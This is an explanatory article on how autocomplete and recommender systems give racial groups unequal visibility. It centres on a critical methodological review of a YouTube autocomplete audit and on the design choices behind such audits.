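# Unequal visibility of racial groups in recommendation and suggestion systems, and how it is measured

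## What unequal visibility means, and how suggestions and recommendations are produced

On search engines, video sites and social networks, unequal visibility means that suggestions and recommendations mention some racial groups more often than others or list more of their members. A suggestion feature, such as autocomplete, proposes search queries or keywords while or after a user types. A recommender system selects and ranks items, posts or accounts, such as a video to play next or a stranger to follow, for a user who has not searched for them.

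The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, found an extreme case of unequal visibility in Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to target. The tool returned 435 suggestions for "Black girls" and none for "White girls". By output volume, the number of suggestions a system returns for a group, Black girls were far more visible. But Google's own filter flagged 203 of the 435 terms as adult, and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Google said its filters had not worked as intended and did not explain the empty list. Shortly after The Markup asked for comment, Google appears to have blocked all results for phrases that combine a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". This left every group with an output volume of zero, so advertisers with harmless products for Black teenagers also got no suggestions for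 these phrases.

The way such tools build their lists helps explain why one phrase brought up hundreds of terms and the other brought up none, and what, if anything, was unfair about it.

### How autocomplete produces its suggestions

Search suggestions come mainly from the query log, the record of what people have already typed. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Microsoft, describes how the usual system predicts the most likely full query from a partial one, mainly by how often people have entered it. Google describes its own feature in much the same way, and its help page lists word patterns from across the web as another source.

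Video sites may also base suggestions on what people upload. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) state in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* that both creators' uploads and searches shape YouTube's suggestions. Some of the suggestions they collected repeat titles from popular media, such as "white men can't jump", the name of a 1992 film. That fits their claim, though such suggestions could also come from people searching for the film. YouTube's help page *Find videos faster* lists searches and personal viewing history as sources, but not uploads. Ha and colleagues also found many suggestions with no closely related video, and suspected that search patterns produced them.

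The source affects where one looks for the cause of a skewed list. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that pornography companies had probably created more content that Google could associate with "Black girls" than anyone who writes for young Black women. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who had criticised Google's results for the same phrase eight years earlier, partly disagreed, saying that many kinds of Black communities were already online but that search engines did not seem to pick them up.

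After collecting candidates, the system cleans them. Google does not publish how its public search box does this, but Google Cloud's *Autocomplete for search* describes the process for a product sold to online shops. The software uses the past 180 days of shoppers' searches. It corrects misspellings, deletes queries that returned no results, and merges near-identical wordings, keeping only the most popular. It also drops very rare queries, using a cutoff that depends on the statistics of the search log. A shop with fewer than 20,000 recorded searches may lose many of its candidates at this stage.

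A popularity cutoff can widen a gap between groups. Suppose people type each of ten questions about group A 150 times, and each of ten questions about group B 50 times. If the system drops every question typed fewer than 100 times, it keeps all ten about group A and none about group B. A threefold difference in searches then leaves group A with a full list of suggestions and group B with an empty one, even though nobody blocked any questions.

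Next the system matches the remaining candidates to the typed text. Google Cloud offers shops a strict setting, under which "sh" brings up "shoes" but not "red shoes", and a loose one that matches words in any order. YouTube's matching seems even looser. Ha and colleagues typed "A Black man should" and got "how often should a black man wash his hair", and "A Hispanic should" produced "all latino accents", which contains none of the typed words.

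Filters then remove what the platform does not want to show. Hazen and colleagues describe the usual method, in which people label problematic queries from the logs and engineers train models on those examples to catch similar ones. Google also employs teams that remove what its automated systems miss. Suppression, meaning deliberate removal or blocking by the platform, happens at this stage. Google concedes that its cautious systems may also hold back some harmless predictions.

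The system then ranks the remaining candidates based on popularity, language, location, current trends and the user's past searches, and shows only the top few. Google wrote in 2018 that desktop users typically see up to ten predictions and mobile users up to five. This cap hides differences among heavily searched groups, because a desktop user sees ten predictions whether a phrase has twelve remaining candidates or several hundred.

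Google prefers the word "predictions" to "suggestions" because, it says, the feature completes a search the person already meant to make. On this view, predictions are uneven because searches are uneven, and Google warns that topics which look alike will not always bring up similar predictions. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because Google applies a cutoff, a merging step and a set of filters to its log of past searches before showing predictions, and it says itself that autocomplete does not simply display the most common queries. Past searches also account for less of the output than they used to. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, an announcement from May 2026, introduced a search box with AI-powered suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete", but did not explain how much they still depend on past searches.

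### How a recommender system picks items and accounts

A recommender system starts from the user because it has no typed text to complete. YouTube compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. Its homepage relies mainly on watch history, and its "Up next" panel relies mainly on the video that is playing.

The stages are easiest to follow at X, formerly Twitter, which released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). According to a walkthrough by the newsletter codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, one component fetches posts from accounts the user follows, and another uses machine learning to find similar posts across the whole platform. The system then adds details to each post, such as engagement statistics and facts about the author. Scoring components rate the posts, and filters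 discard some of them.

Panels that recommend people work similarly. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (2024) describes several models that together select and rank profiles, and its *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* (2025) describes suggestions based on a user's interests and interactions. Meta says its feeds rank a post higher if people have responded well to it or to similar content, and that the company removes or demotes posts its models predict to be objectionable.

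A group can lose visibility at more than one of these points. A post that the system never fetches is never scored, even if the user would have liked it. Among the posts that are scored, only one can hold each position in the list. *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, a 2021 monograph on search and recommendation, notes that some systems deliberately vary their lists, so once a news article takes the top place, a second article on the same story may lose the next place to one on a different topic, even if it is just as useful. Users pay less attention to items further down the list, so researchers use an item's position to estimate its exposure, the attention it can expect.

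### Subjects, recommended people and users

A system can disadvantage a racial group in several ways, which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) sorts by the group's role. Members of the group may be the subjects of the output, as when an image search for "CEO" shows too many white men. They may be providers, whose work or profiles the system lists, such as candidates in a recruiter's search tool. Or they may be consumers, who use the system, such as home buyers to whom a property site shows only certain neighbourhoods. Unequal visibility concerns the subjects of the output and the people a system recommends. Whether users of different races get equally good service is a separate question with its own measures.

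Search suggestions are text in a search box, so counting them cannot show which videos YouTube recommends. Ha and colleagues collected 99 suggestions about White people, 95 about Black people, 37 about Asian people and 10 about Hispanic people, and inferred that YouTube is also more likely to recommend videos with White and Black people in them. Testing that inference would require studying the recommendations themselves.

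The roles also call for different standards. A recruiter's tool can treat candidates fairly over time by putting different people at the top of different searches. But a person who sees a page of only white male executives gets a skewed impression of executives, whatever the next user sees, so the make-up of each list matters more for subjects.

### Being left out and being portrayed badly

Researchers on algorithmic fairness commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm deprives members of a group of opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or housing. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) also counts withholding information as allocative when it affects people's material well-being. Representational harm affects what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing in society. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*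 (2023) gives an example that Noble made famous, in which a search engine returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Skewed search suggestions mostly risk representational harm. Skewed recommendations of people can cause both kinds, since accounts that a platform keeps recommending gain followers, which means income for some account owners.

Representational harm includes both bad portrayal and omission, which are different problems. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) divide it into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure, and note that erasure is especially hard to identify because it is often a lack of representation. Anyone can judge a demeaning suggestion by looking at the screen, but judging an omission requires an idea of what should have appeared.

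Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) build that requirement into their definition of erasure in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a paper on software that processes language. They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a person, group or topic compared with a better alternative, and they want researchers to state that alternative. For example, a meeting summary that omits one employee's work is erasure if a good summary would have mentioned everyone's. In a ranked list, the de-emphasis may be removal or a lower place. The better alternative must also do less to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern. The empty list for "White girls" probably fails this last condition. The Markup read the empty list as an exemption from the sexualised associations that the tool attached to everyone else, and it is hard to name a history of exclusion that the list continues. A near-empty list for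 Hispanic people is a better candidate for erasure, given their long under-representation in American film.

Liu and colleagues add that analysts must also say what knowledge the output should reflect before they can judge harm from a count. If autocomplete need only mirror past searches, a short list for a group that few people search for is accurate. But users may reasonably expect more. Liu and colleagues compare this to a question-answering system trained only on English text, which people might still expect to know about non-Western traditions. Much of the disagreement over unequal suggestion counts is about which expectation is right.

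### What an output audit can see

An output audit tests a system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and recording what it returns. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms, 25 of them on search and 8 on recommendation. Some auditors read a system's code, but most of the methods he lists work from outside. In these, researchers query the system directly, write programs that impersonate users, or pay real users to test it. Ha and colleagues wrote scripts that opened YouTube in a private browser window, typed each input query (the text meant to trigger suggestions) and stored the suggestions that appeared.

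Such an audit gives firm evidence about what a visitor with no history sees at a certain time and place. The auditor can also change only the name of the group in a query, which makes the comparison between groups fairly clean. But the auditor cannot see how the system produces its suggestions. Hazen and colleagues explain that search companies keep their mechanisms secret so that manipulators cannot get around them, and that outsiders have little access to the logs. When no suggestions appear, the auditor therefore cannot tell whether too few people had typed the phrase or a rule had blocked it, both of which YouTube gives as possible reasons. The auditor also cannot tell how many real users see a given suggestion.

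Recommender systems are harder to audit because their output depends on the account, so the auditor must either build up artificial accounts or recruit real users. Published code is of limited help. When Twitter first released parts of its ranking code in 2023, Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged it heavily redacted and incomplete. Even complete code would not show which accounts the system had recommended to whom. Results also vary between attempts. *Forgetful by Design* (2025), an audit of the interface that researchers' programs use to search YouTube, found that identical queries returned different videos over time. Ha and colleagues checked for this by collecting suggestions in three rounds a few days apart, and found little difference between them. But YouTube keeps changing its suggestions, so their counts describe the summer of 2023.

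## The YouTube autocomplete audit of four racial groups

The counts of 99, 95, 37 and 10 are a by-product of a study of the racial stereotypes people meet when they use YouTube's search box to look into race. Ha and colleagues, three researchers at Rutgers University, reported the counts among the background statistics in the study's supplementary material, and the abstract of the version published in *New Media & Society* in June 2025 does not mention them. They are still useful for measuring unequal visibility because the researchers typed the same queries for every group and explained which results they threw away and why.

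### Design

The researchers chose White, Black, Asian and Hispanic because earlier work on autocomplete and language models had used these categories most often. They wrote 12 group terms to name each group. For White people these were "White", "White person", "White man", "White boy", "White woman" and "White girl", plus the plural of each. They then put every group term into seven query templates. Four templates open a question with "is", "does", "can" or "should", as in "Should an Asian man". Three open a statement using "is", "can" or "should", as in "A Hispanic woman is". This produced 84 input queries for each group and 336 in all.

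The script opened a fresh, logged-out window for each query so that one query could not influence the suggestions for the next, since YouTube may personalise its predictions even for signed-out visitors. YouTube also uses searches that are trending in the visitor's area, so the researchers used a virtual private network to make their computer appear to be in New Jersey, California, Georgia, Texas and Washington. They collected suggestions in three rounds in July and August 2023, for a total of 5,040 searches if they ran every query each time.

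The five states gave similar results. The researchers compared the other states with New Jersey, which returned the most suggestions, and reported agreement of 97.32% for Texas, 95.54% for Georgia, 91.67% for California and 86.61% for Washington. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 336 queries (291 for Washington, for example), so it is probably the share of queries on which that state matched New Jersey. If so, a query that returned nothing in either state counts as a match, and only 95 queries produced a relevant suggestion in any state. Agreement among the queries that did return something could therefore be much lower. Washington would differ from New Jersey on 45 queries, although some of these may have differed only in suggestions that the researchers later discarded.

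YouTube has since added a chat-style search tool called Ask YouTube, which it began testing in April 2026 and brought to its mobile app in the United States in October (McNeal, 2026, *YouTube's chat-style search lands on mobile*). An audit of the ordinary search box does not cover what people see in Ask YouTube.

### From 534 results to 217

After merging the five states and three rounds, Ha and colleagues had 534 results. This total must leave out most repeats between runs, since 95 queries that returned suggestions in 15 runs would otherwise have given well over a thousand. Merging also gives a suggestion that appeared once, in one state, the same weight as one that appeared every time. The researchers acknowledge this and say they preferred the fuller list. The merged list is longer than what any single visitor could have seen.

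They then removed 233 results, 44% of the total, that did not refer to people. "White" and "black" are also colours, so the unfinished query "Is a white" can bring up suggestions about objects. The rule came from *Why do white people have thin lips?* (Baker and Potts, 2013), a study that sorted the 2,690 questions Google suggested for phrases such as "why are blacks". Keeping the suggestions about colours would have inflated the White and Black totals and made the other two groups look even further behind.

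Deleting the suggestions about colours may still leave the White and Black totals somewhat too low, because each list has a limited number of places and suggestions about colours may have displaced suggestions about people. If "Are blacks" brought up ten suggestions about colours and none about people, the researchers would also have counted it as a query that produced nothing.

Haak and Schaer (2022) handled an ambiguous name more drastically, by removing it. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* collected Google's suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians, including the former minister Gerd Müller, who shares his name with a more famous footballer. Most of the suggestions for his name concerned the footballer, so they dropped the name and all the suggestions collected from it, which removed 610 of their 8,689 distinct suggestions. Nobody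 studying race can drop "White" altogether, but the YouTube audit could have left out the bare terms, such as "White" and "Whites", for all four groups. That would have kept 70 queries per group, such as "Can a White woman", in which the colour meaning is much less of a problem.

The researchers then removed duplicates, which reduced the total from 301 suggestions to 241. For example, "How often should a black man wash his hair" came up for "Should a Black", "Should a Black man" and "A Black man should", and they counted it once. The 241 are therefore different suggestions, while the 301 are closer to the number of times a suggestion appeared, which is more useful for measuring how often users come across a group. The researchers do not split the 301 by group, but this step may have removed more suggestions about Black people than about other groups. Their supplement lists the quoted suggestions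 whose wording departed from the query. Six of these came from more than one query, and five of the six are about Black people.

The audit removed only exact duplicates, so the hair question about a Black man, the hair question about a Black woman and a question about how often a Black man should wash his beard count as three suggestions. "White men can't jump", "white boys can't dance" and "white people can't dance" also count as three.

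Finally, the researchers sorted the suggestions into themes and excluded 24 that did not fit any, leaving 217. Adding up their figures for each theme shows that the exclusions were very uneven: 1 of 99 suggestions for White people, 8 of 95 for Black people, 9 of 37 for Asian people and 6 of 10 for Hispanic people.

| Group | Input queries | Queries with at least one relevant suggestion | Different suggestions | Suggestions left after coding |
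|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 84 | 36 | 99 | 98 |
| Black | 84 | 35 | 95 | 87 |
| Asian | 84 | 17 | 37 | 28 |
| Hispanic | 84 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 336 | 95 | 241 | 217 |

White people had about 10 times as many suggestions as Hispanic people before the suggestions were sorted into themes, and about 25 times as many afterward. The themes may be part of the reason the gap grew. The researchers built them from the suggestions they had, four-fifths of which came from White and Black queries, so a subject that came up only for Hispanic people had little chance of recurring often enough to become a theme. The 241 suggestions from before the sorting are therefore better for measuring output volume, and the 217 left after it are suitable only for comparing themes.

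The total of 241 suggestions also depends slightly on judgement. Another version of the supplement gives 246, split 102, 96, 38 and 10 across the groups, with 36, 36, 18 and 7 productive queries. It describes removing duplicates before non-human results, but the order should not change the outcome if the rules stay the same, so the researchers probably changed their minds about a few borderline suggestions. The counts differ by at most three per group, which does not matter much for the overall pattern.

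### Which group a suggestion belongs to

The researchers counted each suggestion under the group in the query that produced it, whatever the suggestion was about. "Do white girls like latinos" counts as White because it came from a query about White girls. "Can a white person wear a kimono" also counts as White, and "can a black man marry an arab woman" counts as Black. If the researchers had counted every group that a suggestion mentions, the question about Latinos would also have raised the Hispanic total from 10 to 11. That is a 10% increase, whereas one more suggestion would hardly change the White total.

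YouTube seems to match queries loosely, so the suggestions also stray from the queries' wording. "Is a Black man" produced "pretend there is a black man chasing you", and "An Asian is" produced "when an asian is your substitute". The queries "Black men can" and "Black people can" returned at least 11 suggestions about what Black people cannot do, including "black man can't dance". The design therefore doesn't control what kind of sentence comes back, even though it holds the typed words constant across groups.

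Several of these suggestions contain "man" where the researchers typed "men". Singular and plural queries can evidently draw on the same material, so the 84 queries are not 84 independent tests of how much YouTube has to offer on a group.

Loose matching makes it harder to decide which suggestions are relevant. Haak and Schaer discarded any suggestion that no longer contained the politician's name or a spelling variant of it. The same rule would have removed at least two of the ten suggestions for Hispanic people, "all latino accents" and "woman with spanish accent", unless the auditor accepted "Latino" and "Spanish" as variants. Ha and colleagues kept both because they checked only whether a suggestion referred to people.

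### Whether the counts show whose videos are visible

Ha and colleagues base their inference about recommended videos on the group totals alone. They add that "videos with Whites and Blacks are more visible" on YouTube.

Autocomplete suggestions can affect recommended videos only indirectly. When a user picks a suggestion, YouTube runs an ordinary search. According to YouTube's help pages, the search system ranks videos by how well their titles, tags, descriptions and content match the query, by signals such as how long people watched them for that query, and by how expert and trustworthy the channel appears. Recommendations come from a separate system, but YouTube lists search history among the signals for future recommendations. Someone who keeps picking suggestions about Black people may therefore see more such videos later. The audit's data are not enough to determine how strong this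 effect is.

The wording of a suggestion also does not reliably show who is in the videos. The researchers opened about ten top videos for each suggestion to understand what it referred to. The top video for "black woman can't buy a dress" shows a White shop assistant and manager treating a Black customer worse than a White one. Most of the suggestions that made fun of Asian people led to videos by one comedian, Steven He, who is Chinese-Irish and had 12.3 million subscribers. The researchers classed 17 of the suggestions from Asian queries as ethnic humour, so a large part of the Asian total may be due to the popularity of one channel. A count of the people in the top videos would have come closer to measuring visibility, but the researchers do not report one.

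The number of suggestions containing "white" may also understate how visible White people are on YouTube. People type "white" when race is the subject. A viewer looking for a cooking lesson or a football match has no reason to type it, but may still get a video full of White people. The count therefore reflects how often people search for White people as a race, and it could be low even if most of the faces on the site were White.

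Common Sense Media's *YouTube videos devoid of diversity* offers more direct evidence of which groups viewers see. This American non-profit, which advises families on media, worked with the University of Michigan to collect lists of the last videos that 254 children and teenagers had watched on YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Researchers then coded 1,242 videos for the ethnic and racial groups they represented. Viewing lists mix recommendations with searches and personal choice, so they do not isolate what YouTube recommends either. Only two of the videos discussed race or ethnicity. Adults may watch more such videos, but the figure suggests that searches naming a race lead to only a small share of what people watch on YouTube.

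### Whether YouTube under-represents minority groups

The researchers also conclude that YouTube "under-represents minoritized racial groups" in its suggestions, but their figures fit this poorly. Queries about Black people, one of the minoritised groups, brought up 95 suggestions against 99 for White people, with 35 productive queries against 36. The three minority groups averaged 47 suggestions each, about half the White total, but they ranged from 10 to 95. The other version of the supplement says that YouTube under-represents "specific racial groups", which is closer to the data. The counts support the narrower claim that queries about Asian and Hispanic people brought up far fewer suggestions than the same queries about White and Black people.

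Even in this narrower claim, "under-represents" implies a correct share, which the researchers do not state. They seem to have had equal shares in mind, since they typed the same number of queries for every group. Comparing against each group's share of the population or of searches would lead to different conclusions, especially for Black people.

It also suggests that YouTube is the cause, but the researchers say they cannot tell how far users' own biased searches shape the suggestions. They cite evidence that search volume may matter less than people assume, so they concentrate on describing the output. YouTube tells users that its predictions are not statements by the company or by other people about the search term. That disclaimer may address a complaint about the wording of one suggestion, but it does not explain why one group gets ten times as many suggestions as another.

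The total for Hispanics, ten suggestions, is the smallest of the four and the hardest to interpret. Ha and colleagues caution that people tend to treat Hispanics as a single group "despite their heterogeneous and complex ethnic roots", yet all 84 of their queries for this group use "Hispanic" or "Hispanics". Someone curious about Mexican Americans or Puerto Ricans would probably type those names, and someone else would type "Latino". Loose matching brought in a little of this material, but the total mainly reflects one word, and another word could have given a different total. Ha and colleagues also cite an audit of Yahoo's autocomplete that found a large number of negative stereotypes about Latinos.

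## Which queries are typed, and how many

Ha and colleagues typed 84 queries about each group, so the gap between 99 and 10 suggestions does not come from typing more queries about one group. Auditors who type unequal numbers of queries have to correct for it by calculating suggestions per query, the number of different suggestions for a group divided by the number of queries typed for it. Suppose an auditor types 100 queries about one group and collects 200 different suggestions, then types 40 about another group and collects 120. The first group has two-thirds more suggestions, but it has only 2.0 suggestions per query, while the second has 3.0.

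The same reversal occurs in real data. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, used the autocomplete of Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to collect traits that people associate with social groups. After cleaning, they had 713 traits for professions and 171 for age groups. But they had looked up 115 professions and only 11 age groups, using five templates for each group, so they had about 6 traits per profession and 16 per age group.

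The number of suggestions per query can also mislead, because queries about one group overlap and each further query tends to add fewer new suggestions. In the invented example, the first 40 queries about the first group might have produced 130 suggestions and the other 60 only 70 more. With 40 queries each, the first group would lead by 130 to 120, even though its rate over all 100 queries is lower. It is best to type the same number of queries for every group from the start. An auditor who already has unequal data can draw 40 of the 100 queries at random, count the different suggestions, repeat the draw many times and compare the average with 120.

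In the YouTube audit, the rates are 1.18 for White people, 1.13 for Black people, 0.44 for Asian people and 0.12 for Hispanic people. The denominator is always 84, so the rates give no more information than the raw counts.

### The words that name a group

Using the same number of queries for each group is a fair test only if the queries use equally common names for the groups. People can type "Hispanic", "Latino" or a nationality, and "Black" or "African American", and each term has its own search traffic and so its own suggestions. Ha and colleagues suspect that people use words like "Latino" and "Mexican" in place of "Hispanic" more often than they use "Caucasian" or "African-American" for the other groups, and they recommend adding such words to future audits. If they are right, adding synonyms would raise the Hispanic total more than the others, but their data cannot show by how much.

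Many researchers take their terms from published lists. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), a study of chatbots that borrows its method from search audits, covers more than 170 groups. Its list comes from an earlier audit, which combined two older lists, removed colloquialisms and matched the categories to the groups that Google's moderation policy protects. A shared list makes studies easier to compare, but removing colloquialisms is a mistake when measuring output volume, because people may type those words. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, paid more attention to usage when they translated such a list for Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. For grandparents, for example, they chose the Chinese words for a father's parents because these were more relevant to Baidu searches than the words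 for a mother's parents.

Google Trends, a public tool that shows how popular searches are, can help in choosing synonyms. It reports only relative figures, scaled to the highest value in each request. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (Pradel, Haak and colleagues, 2024) explains that results from separate requests therefore cannot be merged, which ruled the tool out for its comparison of hundreds of names. But a few synonyms for one group fit into a single request. Google's warning against comparing autocomplete with Trends matters less here, because the auditor only wants to know how often people use each word. Google also does not apply its autocomplete removal policies to Trends, so a word's traffic appears there even if Google blocks its suggestions. The auditor should look up phrases such as "Mexican people", since many searches for "Mexican" are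 about food.

"Mexican" is also narrower than "Hispanic". An auditor who adds nationalities for one group should add them for all, for example "Chinese" and "Indian" for Asian people. Otherwise, the group with the longest list of names will have the most chances to produce suggestions. New words also don't always fit the YouTube audit's pattern of group terms. "Latina" already means a woman, so few people are likely to type "Latina woman", and that query could return few suggestions even if "Latinas" returns a full list.

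An auditor who queries several words for each group has to decide how to combine the results. Counting the distinct suggestions across all the words favours the group with the most synonyms. A plain average of the words' rates, measured in suggestions per query, gives rare and common words equal weight. A weighted average multiplies each word's rate by its share of the group's searches and adds up the results. Suppose that "Hispanic" accounts for 20% of searches and returns 0.1 suggestions per query, while "Latino" accounts for 80% and returns 1.1. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.9, compared with a plain average of 0.6. The weighted average estimates how many suggestions a typical search for the group returns, but it depends on rough traffic data.

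Because these choices can change a group's figure so much, auditors should also publish, for each term, how many queries used it, how many of those returned something, and how many different suggestions they produced. The counts of different suggestions will usually add up to more than the group's total, since the same suggestion can appear for both "Hispanic" and "Latino". But the results for each term would show whether a group has few suggestions under every name or only under the one the auditor chose.

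### Templates, overlapping queries and the limit on list length

The wording around the group term also affects how many suggestions appear, and which ones. Choenni and colleagues found that longer, more elaborate templates produced few suggestions, probably because people keep their searches short. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues found that two Chinese wordings of the same question on Baidu returned nearly 1,180 suggestions each but had only 579 in common.

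A template's subject can also favour one group. Two of the seven YouTube templates use "can", which invites questions about ability and permission. People ask whether White people may wear a kimono or a durag, or can dance and rap. These two themes, talent and cultural heritage, account for 69 of the 98 White suggestions left after coding, compared with 19 of the 87 Black suggestions, four of the 28 Asian ones and none of the four Hispanic ones. Some of the White total may therefore come from the choice of "can", and templates with "why" or "how" might have given a different balance. An auditor can check this by leaving out one template at a time and recalculating the totals. If removing a single template changes the order of the groups, that order depends on the template.

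Such checks work better with many queries. Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in google's "autocomplete" Function*, recorded Google's predictions in the United States for 720 search terms on older men and women. Their study is not about race, but it uses far more queries for each comparison than the YouTube audit, which had 336 for four groups. They found that predictions for older men were mostly about romance and sexuality, while those for older women were mostly about bodily changes and sexual and reproductive health.

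More queries do not always mean more information. Anything that completes "Should a Black man" also completes "Should a Black", so the shorter query partly repeats the longer one. Singular and plural forms overlap too, so the 84 queries per group in the YouTube audit are better seen as 42 pairs. Counting the distinct suggestions within each pair, and treating the pair as one observation, would more accurately show how much evidence there is. Auditors should also report the total number of suggestions for each group, including repeats.

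Each list shows at most about ten suggestions. This limit hides differences between popular groups but does not affect a group with two or three suggestions per list. In the YouTube data, queries that produced anything relevant had about three relevant suggestions on average, so the limit probably hid little for Hispanic people. It may have mattered more for White and Black people, since suggestions about colours took some of the places. Reporting the share of queries that returned a full list, including irrelevant suggestions, would show how large the problem is.

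Typing more text gets around the limit of ten suggestions per query, because the list changes with each new character. Google gives the example of "san f", which brings up San Francisco, and "san fe", which brings up San Fernando instead. An auditor can add each letter from a to z to a query in turn, which gives 27 lists, including the original, and up to 270 suggestions.

### Feeding suggestions back as new queries

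Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Autocomplete*, compared Google with Bing using a method they call recursive algorithm interrogation, and released software for it. The auditor types a starting query, called the root, and records the suggestions. Each suggestion then becomes a new query, and the process repeats until nothing new appears or the auditor reaches a chosen depth. The result is a tree of suggestions.

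The audit of German politicians by Haak and Schaer used this method to look for bias by gender, age, party and political role. They started with the names of 55 politicians, 35 of them men, and added each letter from a to z to each name to get more first-level suggestions. They then followed Google's suggestions eight levels deep over two days in February 2022. One branch led from Annalena Baerbock, then foreign minister, to "address", "address private" and "address private potsdam". The crawl produced 21,407 suggestions, or 8,899 distinct ones after they removed the politicians' names.

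The tree for Andreas Bovenschulte, the head of the government of Bremen, had 48 different suggestions, and the tree for Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, had 800. The ordinary search box would have shown at most ten for either politician.

When Haak and Schaer discarded a suggestion that had lost the politician's name, they also removed every suggestion below it in the tree. For example, the name Volker Wissing led to "wissing", which is also a town, and from there to suggestions unrelated to the minister. They then automatically sorted the remaining suggestions into politics, places and personal matters, and tested whether the mix differed between groups of politicians. Women had a larger share of political suggestions than men, and current ministers had a larger share than other politicians. Former ministers had more personal suggestions. The total number of suggestions did not differ significantly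 between any of the groups, but with 54 names left after cleaning, the tests could have detected only a large difference.

The result for women is the opposite of what earlier studies had found from top-level suggestions alone. *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (2021), by the same two researchers, had found that political suggestions were rarer and lower on the list for women. To explain the difference, they concluded that the deeper levels may have a different mix of topics from the first ten suggestions, or that automatic sorting may not work well enough on such short texts. The difference could also arise because the 2022 audit covered only leading politicians, whereas the 2021 study covered 1,238 politicians of known gender, many of them ordinary members of parliament. The 2022 result is also only just significant (p = 0.045), and since Haak and Schaer tested several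 characteristics against several topics, one or two results like that could have come up by chance.

Starting from "hispanic people" and adding letters would show whether YouTube has suggestions about Hispanic people that the YouTube audit's seven templates missed. For White and Black people, the same method would show how many suggestions the limit on list length had hidden.

The errors would probably be worse than with politicians. Pruning removed only 210 of Haak and Schaer's 8,899 suggestions, because most names are distinctive. Colour words are not, so a rule that only checks for the group term would keep a suggestion about white shoes and every suggestion branching from it. Auditors would need people to check the first levels by hand. They would also need a list of accepted variants such as "Latino", because removing a suggestion removes its whole branch. Suggestions that mention two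 groups would also distort the results more. "Do white girls like latinos" could lead from the White tree into a whole branch about Latinos, which the auditor would count as White.

When every suggestion becomes a new query, forming a tree, a group with more suggestions automatically gets more queries, so the number of suggestions per query no longer works as a measure. The auditor should start each group with the same number of root queries, follow them to the same depth, and compare the sizes of the trees. Even then, tree size measures how much material the system has about a group, not how much of it users see, since few users will see a suggestion eight levels down. Haak and Schaer had no evidence of how much attention each level gets, so they counted all levels equally.

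### Place, language, account and time

Google's suggestions depend on where the user is. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, gives the example of "driving test", which brings up different predictions in California than elsewhere. Pradel and colleagues also found differences between countries. In June 2019, after Angela Merkel had visibly trembled at a public event, her name brought up "trembles" and "sick" in Germany and France but not in Portugal. Other systems may not vary by location. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues got the same results from Baidu in China, Italy and Singapore.

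In the YouTube audit, the overall agreement between the five American states is weak evidence that they agree on the smaller groups, because the ten Hispanic suggestions could differ completely between Texas and Washington without changing the overall agreement much. Auditors should compare places separately for each group, especially when a group's share of the population varies from place to place.

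Many Hispanic people in the United States search in Spanish, and an audit that uses only English queries misses the suggestions they see. The platform may also moderate suggestions differently in each language. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, repeated queries that had once produced offensive results and found that Google moderated autocompletion more heavily in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. A group could therefore have more suggestions in one language than in another because of moderation rather than user interest.

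Signed-in users may also see their own past searches and personalised predictions. Auditors can avoid this by working logged out, but then the data doesn't quite match what any user sees. For example, someone who often searches for Latino comedians may get far more suggestions about Latinos than the audit found. Auditors could set up accounts with different search histories, but the results would then depend on the histories they invented.

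Suggestions also change over time, and the best evidence of how fast comes from research on politicians. For *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions*, Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues (2019) queried Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo twice a day for the names of 629 German politicians. They scored the agreement between two lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top suggestions. Consecutive Google lists scored 0.98 on average, but after a year agreement with the first list had fallen to about 0.45. Some suggestions stayed for most of the period, and others came and went with the news. The study is not about race, and lists for "Black people" or "Asian people" may change faster or more slowly than lists for politicians. Still, it suggests that the three rounds of the YouTube audit, a few days apart, could only catch day-to-day variation.

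The same study shows the risk of relying on a single search engine. Only 85 of the 10,357 different suggestions it collected appeared on all three engines. The overlap was small partly because the researchers used German settings for Google and Bing and English ones for DuckDuckGo.

Collecting suggestions repeatedly solves some of these problems, but it can distort the comparison if the auditor counts every different suggestion collected. For example, two groups might always have ten suggestions each, but one list never changes while the other replaces five with new ones every month. After a year of monthly collection, the first group has 10 different suggestions and the second has 65, although a visitor would have seen ten for either group on any day. Suggestions do change at different rates for different groups. Pradel and colleagues followed 793 politicians in ten countries for two years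 and found that suggestions changed considerably faster in a politician's own country and very slightly faster for women than for men.

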